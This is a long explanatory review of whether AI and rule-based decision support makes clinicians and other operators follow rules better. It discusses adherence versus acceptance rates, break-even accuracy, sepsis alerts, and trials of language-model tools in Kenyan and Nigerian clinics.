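# Does AI decision support make human operators follow rules better or worse?

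## What following a rule means and how it is measured

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a score and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to check prescriptions, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, armed forces to propose targets, and AI developers to help their staff inspect the work of other AI systems. The tools range from a few if-then conditions run over a patient's record to large machine-learning models. The operator, the person who receives the output and decides what to do, already has rules to follow, such as treatment guidelines, bail law, the laws of war or a company's safety procedures. The question is whether the software's advice makes operators follow those rules more or less often.

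In the last century, McDonald, Hui and colleagues tested computer reminders that showed doctors when preventive care, such as an influenza vaccination, was due. The systematic review *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue* reports that doctors with and without the reminders stated similarly strong intentions to vaccinate. But doctors without reminders acted on 20% of the indications for influenza vaccine and 14% of those for pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 46% and 51% for doctors with reminders.

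The doctors in the control group agreed with the rule but did not act on it, presumably because they had other things to deal with during the visit. With reminders, doctors followed the rule more often, but about half of the indications were still not acted on. The percentages do not show whether those patients refused, had a medical reason to go without, or were overlooked again, or how many people avoided influenza because of the reminders.

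### Steps and standards

Some rules name a specific step, such as "Give the vaccine". Anyone with access to the record can check whether the doctor did it, and two checkers will nearly always agree. Other rules set a standard that takes judgement to apply. International humanitarian law (the laws of war), for example, forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Logs don't record whether the expected harm was excessive, so a reviewer has to find out what the commander knew at the time and judge how a reasonable person would have weighed it.

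Many medical rules fall between the two. A limit on an antibiotic dose looks like a step, but deciding whether it should apply to a particular patient with failing kidneys and a severe infection takes judgement. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Although the three had worked out criteria together beforehand, their agreement on whether the prescribing physician had responded appropriately reached a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained reviewers differ that much over a prescription, a change of a few percentage points in how often people meet a standard is hard to distinguish from the effect of using different reviewers.

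Steps are also much easier than standards to check by computer. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of machine-readable guidelines, 14 of which measured adherence. The most common method was to turn each recommendation into a condition and a required action, then check patient records against them. The ease of checking steps is probably one reason why there is much more evidence on steps than on standards, and it is a reason for care when applying clinical results to the battlefield.

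Philosophers distinguish following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. A doctor who clicks "accept" on every prompt conforms to the vaccination guideline without thinking about it. Adherence rates measure only conformity, which is usually enough for the patient. The difference matters when the prompt is wrong or the software is down, because an operator who was never applying the rule has nothing else to rely on.

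### Adherence, acceptance and outcome

Rule adherence, the acceptance rate and the outcome get mixed up in this literature. Rule adherence is the share of cases in which the operator's action conforms to the applicable rule, whatever the machine recommended. The acceptance rate is the share of the machine's recommendations that the operator follows, whether or not those recommendations conform to the rule. The outcome is the result the rule is meant to produce, such as fewer cases of influenza or fewer civilian deaths.

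Acceptance is the easiest of these to measure because the software logs it. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a study of 96 clinical alerts, is typical. Its main outcome was whether the clinician responded to an alert by doing something other than acknowledging, deferring or dismissing it, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. This is a fair measure of engagement, but it counts a clinician who orders an unnecessary test as responsive and one who rightly dismisses the alert as unresponsive.

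A two-by-two table shows how much acceptance and adherence can differ. It assumes a choice between two actions, one of which follows the rule.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice agrees with the rule** | Rule kept | Rule broken |
| **Advice conflicts with the rule** | Rule broken | Rule kept |

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations an operator follows. Adherence is the share of cases in which the operator keeps the rule, either by following a recommendation that agrees with it or by rejecting one that conflicts with it. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 agree with the rule and 40 conflict with it. An operator who follows 57 of the 60 and 38 of the 40 has an acceptance rate of 95% but keeps the rule in only 59 cases (the 57, plus the two conflicting recommendations rejected). A colleague who follows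 54 of the 60 and 6 of the 40 has an acceptance rate of 60% but keeps the rule in 88 cases (the 54, plus 34 rejected). A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would probably worry about the colleague, who keeps the rule more often.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general relation between how often operators follow AI advice and how often they decide correctly. It measures correct decisions rather than rule-following. If the advice is right 70% of the time and the operator follows 70% of it, the share of correct decisions can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the operator follows. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad, and so rejects 30% of it roughly at random, will average 58%, compared with 70% from accepting everything. Overriding the advice helps only when the operator has some ability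 to pick out the errors. The paper also describes two hypothetical interventions that both raise correct decisions from 50% to 60%, one by cutting acceptance of the advice from 50% to 30% and the other by raising it to 90%.

Studies use "adherence" in two senses. Schoeffer and colleagues use it for following the machine's advice, as does *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which sorts responses to that advice into correct adherence, detrimental overriding, detrimental adherence and corrective overriding. Medical papers mostly use it for following the guideline. A finding that AI "raised adherence" could therefore mean either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly notes that agreement with the AI does not by itself show whether people were right to agree.

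Park and colleagues filled in the table with real cases. Physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (92.9%), and reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified and 92.4% of all responses appropriate. The reviewers found only 28 of the alerts clinically appropriate, and the physicians did less well on these, following 13 and overriding 15. The physicians also followed 8 alerts that they should have ignored, and the reviewers could not classify the remaining 6 responses. These figures do not describe drug alerts in general, since the researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts physicians often override.

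Even the override rate depends on what researchers count as an override. An earlier study by the same group used the system's logs and found a rate of 61.9%. When the researchers later read the patients' records, they found that many physicians had withdrawn an order after an alert and then entered the identical order again. They counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override, which accounts for part of the rise in the rate, though the hospital had also switched to a different drug database between the two studies.

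The table omits cases in which an operator rejects a wrong dose and then chooses another wrong dose, which can happen when there are more than two options. A good override therefore does not guarantee a good action. The table also omits cases in which the machine gave no advice. An acceptance rate leaves these out, but adherence has to include them, because a doctor can forget a vaccine for which there was no reminder.

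### Departures that are right

A guideline describes what is best for most patients with a condition, but a rigid indicator records a failure whenever a patient doesn't receive the recommended treatment, even if that patient is an exception. The standard example, used in *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, is that patients with a heart attack should receive aspirin on admission unless they are allergic to it. *From exception to insight*, on appeals within a national programme of hospital quality measurement, adds patients who decline a procedure, arrive too late for it, or have other illnesses that rule out the usual treatment.

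The adherence score depends on how an auditor counts justified exceptions. In a hypothetical group of ten heart-attack patients, seven receive aspirin, one rightly goes without because of an allergy, and two go without for no good reason. Adherence is 70% if the auditor counts the allergic patient as a failure, 78% (seven of nine) if the auditor excludes that patient, and 80% if the auditor counts withholding aspirin from that patient as adherence. This 10-point difference, with no change in care, is as large as the effect of many interventions.

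In *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) conclude that software able to recommend only what guidelines prescribe would be undesirable. They argue that guidelines are recommendations and don't cover every situation, and that in a patient with several illnesses, the correct treatment for one can make another worse. Such software would always match the text of the guideline but would give bad advice to the patients whose cases need the most thought.

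Doctors who depart from a guideline do not always have a good reason. In 2010 Stephen Persell and colleagues checked the exceptions that physicians had recorded when they did not follow a quality measure, and Cardiovascular Business, in *AIM*, reported that 94% were appropriate. But that figure covers only physicians who recorded a reason, not those who forgot, like the control group in the vaccination study. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* also cautions that the findings could differ at other sites or where money depends on the score. Hoang and colleagues found that software can detect a deviation automatically, but that whether it was clinically warranted remains "largely unresolved" in the studies they reviewed.

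The cleanest way to handle justified exceptions is to write them into the rule. A doctor who withholds aspirin from an allergic patient has followed the rule "Give aspirin unless the patient is allergic". Law already works roughly this way. A soldier may not attack civilians just because the case is unusual, and any latitude comes from the law's own exceptions and from words like "excessive". Departing from a binding legal prohibition is therefore almost always a violation, whereas departing from a clinical guideline can be good medicine.

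### The break-even point

An aid that is sometimes wrong can still raise adherence, and how often it may be wrong is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose operators working alone keep the rule in a share C0 of cases. With the aid they keep it in a share cR of the cases where the advice is right, and in a share cW of the cases where it is wrong. "Right" means that the advice conforms to the rule, exceptions included. If a share p of the advice is right, adherence with the aid is

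p·cR + (1 − p)·cW

The aid helps only if this is larger than C0. As long as operators do better with good advice than with bad, that is the same as

p > (C0 − cW) / (cR − cW)

If operators follow the rule 70% of the time without advice, 85% with good advice and 50% with bad advice, then good advice raises compliance by 15 points and bad advice lowers it by 20. At least 20/35 of the advice, or about 57%, must then be good for overall compliance to stay at or above 70%.

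The more often operators follow the rule on their own, the more accurate the aid must be to improve on that. If they follow it 80% of the time alone and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 86%. If they spot errors so well that bad advice does no harm, any amount of good advice helps. If the aid distracts them so much that they follow the rule less often than they did alone, even when its advice is right, no level of accuracy will make it helpful.

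The formula treats C0 as a single number, which assumes that unaided operators do equally well on cases the machine gets right and cases it gets wrong. They probably don't, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared people's choices with and without AI advice in ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When one unaided person and the AI disagreed, they also brought in a second unaided person to break the tie. The second person chose the correct answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong.

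Suppose the 70% in the example is an average of 75% on the cases that the aid gets right and 55% on those it gets wrong, with the aid right three times in four. Good advice then raises adherence by 10 points and bad advice lowers it by 5, so the break-even point is 33% instead of 57%. This aid helps under either threshold, raising adherence from 70% to about 76%, but someone who applied the 57% threshold to a weaker aid could wrongly reject it. When unaided adherence differs between the two kinds of case, it is safer to compare gain and loss directly. The aid helps if p exceeds the loss from bad advice divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

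We can apply this to the results of Berger and colleagues. They imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong, so the break-even point is an AI accuracy near 49%. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so advice raised accuracy by roughly 3 points overall. The gain is small because people tended to keep their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These tasks had a correct answer and no rule to follow, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting what would happen in a court or a clinic.

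In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation and estimated the crossover at 65% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They wanted to know whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to be useful. The answer depended on whether they counted the occasions when the program correctly gave no warning. Its accuracy was above the top of the interval if they counted all of them and below the bottom if they counted none. They also tried positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and found no reliable link with performance. A vendor's claim that a tool is "90% accurate" is therefore hard to compare with any threshold without knowing how the accuracy was calculated.

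The formula also holds cR and cW constant as p varies, but people adjust. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, operators depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but they may keep depending on it when its reliability falls below around 75%, even where they would do better to ignore it. Psychologists call the tendency to give machine output more weight than it deserves automation bias, which appears in the formula as a low cW.

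### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial measures the net effect directly, because some operators get the aid and others do not over the same period. In medicine, researchers often randomise whole practices. *Effectiveness of computerized point-of-care reminders on adherence with multiple clinical recommendations*, the protocol for a trial in Spanish primary care, assigns teams of doctors and nurses to one of three kinds of pop-up reminder or to the usual feedback alone. Randomising groups makes sense because a doctor who sees a reminder for one patient may well remember the rule for the next, and comparing patients within one practice would then understate the effect. Trials seldom give cR and cW separately, which requires someone to judge each recommendation case by case. Without those figures, it is hard to predict how a better or worse version of the tool would do.

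Before-and-after studies are cheaper and more common. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 weeks of data from before the redesign of a clinical advisory with 19 weeks from after it. In any such study, staff, seasons and guidelines also change between the two periods, so the measured difference includes the effects of those changes.

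In the laboratory, the experimenter can choose p, the share of questions on which the AI's advice is right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) set p to zero in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by picking questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for error made people follow the AI less and answer more accurately. The experiment was designed to measure the harm bad advice can do, not the net effect of AI advice, since assistants in ordinary use are right much of the time.

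Nobody runs randomised trials of targeting software in combat, so researchers studying war often have to rely on casualty counts, which are only loosely related to whether an attack followed the rules. An attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the harm the commander expected was not excessive, and an attack aimed at civilians can be a crime even if it misses and kills nobody. Casualty counts also depend on the number of attacks. If new software cuts civilian deaths per strike by a quarter and the force then carries out twice as many strikes, civilian deaths will rise by half.

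## Medical recommendations and adherence to guidelines

Researchers have run well over a hundred controlled trials of decision support in hospitals and clinics. On average, the software raises clinicians' adherence to guidelines by a few percentage points. It is much less clear whether patients end up healthier, both in recent trials of language models and in older trials of pop-up reminders.

### How a recommendation raises adherence

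Software can raise adherence by detecting a missing required step, alerting the clinician before the decision is final, and making the step easy to carry out. In a rule-based system, programmers write the conditions in advance. For example, the system displays a reminder if a patient has diabetes and the record shows no eye examination in the past year. Newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can read a clinician's free-form notes and flag problems that nobody wrote a condition for.

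*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which compares the entry with Kenyan guidelines and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician can still keep the original plan.

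Penda's developers put much of their design work into timing. They first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The later version runs automatically, and the developers cut its response time to under three seconds because slower advice arrived too late to use.

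The software can only check what the clinician has typed. In three of the 12 patient-safety reports Penda reviewed from the study period, the tool could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

Prompts work best on clinicians who accept a rule but have overlooked it, like the doctors in the control group of McDonald's vaccination trial. They help less when a clinician has a reason for not following the rule. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a doctor who is worried that a very sick patient will get worse. The doctor has probably not forgotten the guideline, and reading it again doesn't address that worry.

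### The baseline from rule-based systems

The term "computer reminder" dates from a 1976 trial by McDonald, according to *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*. Shojania and colleagues later reviewed 28 randomised trials of on-screen reminders for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Developing a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention using two theoretical frameworks* reports that the median gain in adherence was 4.2 percentage points, with the middle half of the results between 0.8 and 18.8 points. Computer-generated reminders delivered to doctors on paper did at least as well, with a median gain of 7 points according to *The Role of eHealth in Optimizing Preventive Care*.

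In the largest analysis, Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial compared decision support with usual care over the same period, and most assigned clinicians or practices at random. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. A typical system raised adherence from about 39% to about 45%, so clinicians took roughly one in ten of the recommended steps they would otherwise have missed. Even when Kwan and colleagues counted only the best result from each trial, the gain was 8.5 points, and more than half of the patients still did not receive the recommended care.

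The gain was smallest for prescribing (4.4 points), followed by vaccination (5.9), test ordering (6.8) and documentation (7.1). The confidence intervals overlap, but the order is plausible, since clinicians need less persuasion to record something than to change a drug.

Results varied widely around these averages. In the top quarter of trials, adherence rose by 10 to 62 points. Kwan and colleagues compared trials with and without particular features to find which ones distinguished the successful systems.

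| Feature of the system or trial | Extra gain in adherence (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats children | 14.7 | 8.4 to 21.0 |
| Clinician must record a reason for declining | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Clinician can carry out the step within the system | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| Trial smaller than the median | 3.7 | 0.2 to 7.3 |
| Trial in the United States | 3.7 | 0 to 7.4 |
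| Designers took alert fatigue into account | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |

Two of these features support the account of how reminders work. Systems did better when the clinician could place the order from the reminder itself, and when declining took some effort. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* reports that a review by Shojania and colleagues found on-screen reminders worked better when they asked for a response, and that paper reminders worked better when they left space for the clinician to write an answer.

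But nobody randomised the features, so a hospital that builds one-click ordering may also have better software, better training or keener staff. Small trials may show larger gains because those with disappointing results went unpublished. When Kwan and colleagues considered several features together, only children's care and low adherence at the outset still predicted a larger gain, and the results varied as much as before. They conclude that achieving worthwhile improvement is still "largely a case of trial and error".

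It makes sense that low starting adherence helps, since a group that already follows a rule 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. The larger gains in children's care are harder to explain. Many of those trials took place at large university centres with mature computer systems, but the analysis found no general link between such systems and larger gains.

All these trials measure adherence to the care that the software recommends, which may not match a guideline. Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, note that publications often fail to state the scientific basis of a system's advice, and are planning a review focused on how these systems use guidelines. Until that review is available, the 5.8 points are best read as a gain in adherence to the rules that programmers put into the software.

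Thirty of the trials also reported a yes-or-no clinical endpoint, such as whether the patient reached a target blood pressure, had a bleed or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

### Later reviews and sepsis alerts

Several reviews since 2020 have each covered one area of medicine, and their average effects range from almost no gain to a very large one. Doctors often have to lower drug doses for patients with chronic kidney disease, whose bodies clear many drugs slowly. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, pooled four randomised trials and found that appropriate dosing was 1.76 times as common with decision support. They calculated that the ratio in a new trial would probably fall between 0.75 and 4.14, so a hospital that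 installs such a system could see much better or somewhat worse dosing. Clinicians' compliance with the systems' advice ranged from 17% to 74%.

For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, guidelines often call for drugs that prevent clotting. *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* pooled nine trials with 25,573 patients and found only 1.06 times as many prescriptions with decision support, a difference that could be due to chance. In surgery, *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* reports a larger effect, with the odds of following a guideline 3.24 times as high with decision support. That ratio would raise adherence from 39%, the median in Kwan and colleagues' control groups, to about 68%. But results varied so much across the surgical studies that their average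 is a poor guide to the effect at any particular hospital.

The contrast may arise partly because anti-clotting drugs can also cause bleeding. A doctor who withholds them may have already weighed the risks, and a reminder would not change that decision. Many of the steps around an operation are routine, and staff who skip them are more likely to have forgotten.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder for software because the rule applies only to patients who have the condition, and early cases are easy to miss. The treatment "bundle" requires staff to take blood cultures, give antibiotics, measure lactate (a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues) and, where needed, give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, within the first hours. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes the role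 of machine learning as recognizing sepsis earlier and more reliably. The model estimates each patient's risk from the record and alerts staff when that risk is high.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. With an alert system, staff were 1.52 times as likely to give antibiotics on time and 1.81 times as likely to measure lactate on time. The gains for blood cultures (1.18) and fluids (1.11) were smaller. The risk of death was 19% lower.

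Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, and most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. In ten studies, staff passed on the alert by non-electronic means, such as an announcement in the department. These alerts were associated with a larger improvement in timely antibiotics (2.30 times) than electronic ones (1.24 times), although the estimate is imprecise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having an agreed signal to start treatment, whatever produces it.

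Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a machine-learning alert called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. In just over half of cases, the nurse replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. The researchers used data from the previous two years to forecast results without the alert. Staff completed the sepsis bundle for 53.4% of patients, against a forecast of 48.4%, and 9.5% of patients died in hospital, against a forecast of 11.4%.

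The estimated effect on bundle completion is more reliable than the estimated effect on deaths. Staff completed the bundle for 48.3% of patients before the alert, and the forecast assumed that this level would continue without it. For deaths, the forecast assumed a rise from 10.3% of patients to 11.4% without the alert, and that predicted rise accounts for more than half of the estimated 1.9-point reduction. The study had no comparison department without the alert. It also did not measure harm to patients who set off the alert without having sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

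A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence on adherence. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The gain of about 8 points is slightly above the average that Kwan and colleagues found. Machine learning lets software prompt for a wider range of rules, but these results do not suggest that clinicians respond very differently to its prompts.

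Many studies of medical AI tools do not report whether clinicians followed the tools' recommendations. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found six studies that compared an AI tool with usual care, and most of them omitted this information. In one of the intensive care units studied, only a quarter of the physicians said they used the tool regularly. When a study without this information finds no benefit, readers cannot tell whether the tool's advice was poor or clinicians did not follow it.

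### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda used rule-based prompts before it turned to language models. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to the guidelines those prompts covered rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though there was no control group and Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality. The prompts covered only some common conditions, while clinical officers see patients of all ages with almost any complaint. AI Consult was an attempt to cover the remaining conditions.

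Penda tested the tool by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, across nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The treatment figures imply errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

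When two physicians on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, about as low as in the Seoul study of drug alerts. Such disagreement mostly adds noise and does not favour either group. OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

The software had little effect until managers pushed clinicians to use it. During the first month, clinicians who could see its red alerts left them unresolved in almost as many visits as colleagues who could not, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.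 The later results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software, the coaching and the comparisons.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. But visits with the tool were longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

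*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether the same tool helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral to a higher level of care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged the reported events.

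Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Neither result shows a clear effect. The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

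The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure hospitalisations and deaths, but simulations suggested that this would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes, however, clearly improved. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

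Prescribing did not visibly change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Reviewers judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Among patients who received a malaria drug, 6 of 30 with the tool and 7 of 29 without it had a negative test or no test. These groups are too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever may be an ingrained habit, in which case more information would probably not change it much.

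A treatment plan covers advice and follow-up as well as drugs, so its rating can improve even if the drugs stay the same. The interface let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, and a reviewer cannot tell from a fuller plan how much of it the clinician explained to the patient.

Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the model's responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases they had followed some or all of it. Presumably many of them followed one suggestion but not another that mattered.

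Reviewers in Seoul found that physicians were nearly always right to override alerts, because few of the overridden alerts suited the patient. In Nairobi, clinicians used only part of the advice even though most of it was good, so a more accurate model would not by itself solve the problem there.

The two Kenyan studies had more similar results than their headlines suggest. Both found better notes, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said at follow-up that they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from the alerts, which would make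 the tool look less useful than it is. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of its authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research.

### Two views of the same patients in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician rated both plans without knowing which one came after the model's comments. Because the physician had examined the patient, the study did not have to rely on notes alone. The analysis of these ratings covers 491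 patients because of an error in the early labelling.

The health workers reported that the tool helped them give better care in 95% of cases. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of cases, perhaps partly because they had to fill in an explanation to do so.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw hardly any improvement in the revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered that share by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

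Three academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 of the patients, whom they had not met. By their ratings, the revision reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. By the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients, the drop was under 4 points, which could be chance. The two groups of doctors disagreed about the same plans, but the figures do not describe all patients, because Abaluck and colleagues had picked those whose original plan looked harmful or whose rating had changed a lot.

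Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to act on it, and the academic physicians gave them credit for doing so. The on-site physicians may have thought that the patient had come about something else, did not see blood pressure as a priority or would not keep up the treatment. However, the academic physicians had more training and may have been better judges of the long-term risk. They had no contact with the patient, but they did have the on-site physician's notes and the test results, so missing paperwork cannot explain the whole difference.

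In most studies, the reviewer sees only what the treating clinician wrote down, and the language model reads the same note. If a health worker never asks about a symptom, both can miss it. The note can still look complete and consistent, and the model can improve it in both respects without bringing the plan any closer to what the patient needs.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the health worker's notes mattered by giving the model the physician's description of each patient instead. The model's suggestions about tests improved, but those about drugs changed little. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

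As an objective check, the researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia on patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had asked for them. After the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. But they added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (under 4%) was positive. When the researchers tested everyone who qualified, 11% were positive, so the model was not picking out the patients most likely to have anaemia. Health workers missed as many cases of infection and anaemia as before, and the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions did not clearly change.

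In one case, the model advised a health worker to make sure that a malaria test was positive before treating. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drug. The test would have been positive.

The health workers were told to treat the model's comments as fallible and adopt only those they agreed with, but they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Of the model's 3.8 suggestions per patient, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Based on the published counts, health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model classified the suggestions and the physician's plan is not always right.

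These health workers rejected two-thirds of the suggestions but gained almost no protection by doing so, like the operators in Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis who reject advice roughly at random. A stronger model would make more helpful suggestions, but most of the benefit would be lost if health workers still followed only 37% of them.

### Does better process mean better care?

Medical researchers call adherence a process measure, not an outcome measure. The usual argument for relying on it is that software that makes a beneficial step more common must also benefit patients. This is sound when the step works, reaches patients who need it and is actually carried out. Even then, the effect on outcomes can be too small to detect.

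If a treatment lowers the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%, and decision support raises the share of patients who receive it by 5.8 percentage points, the heart attack rate across all patients falls by about 0.12 points (5.8% of 2 points). A trial would need roughly a million patients in each group to detect this reliably. The median gain of 0.3 points that Kwan and colleagues found on clinical endpoints is therefore about what one would expect if the recommended steps work, but a gain this small would also be unsurprising if many of them did nothing.

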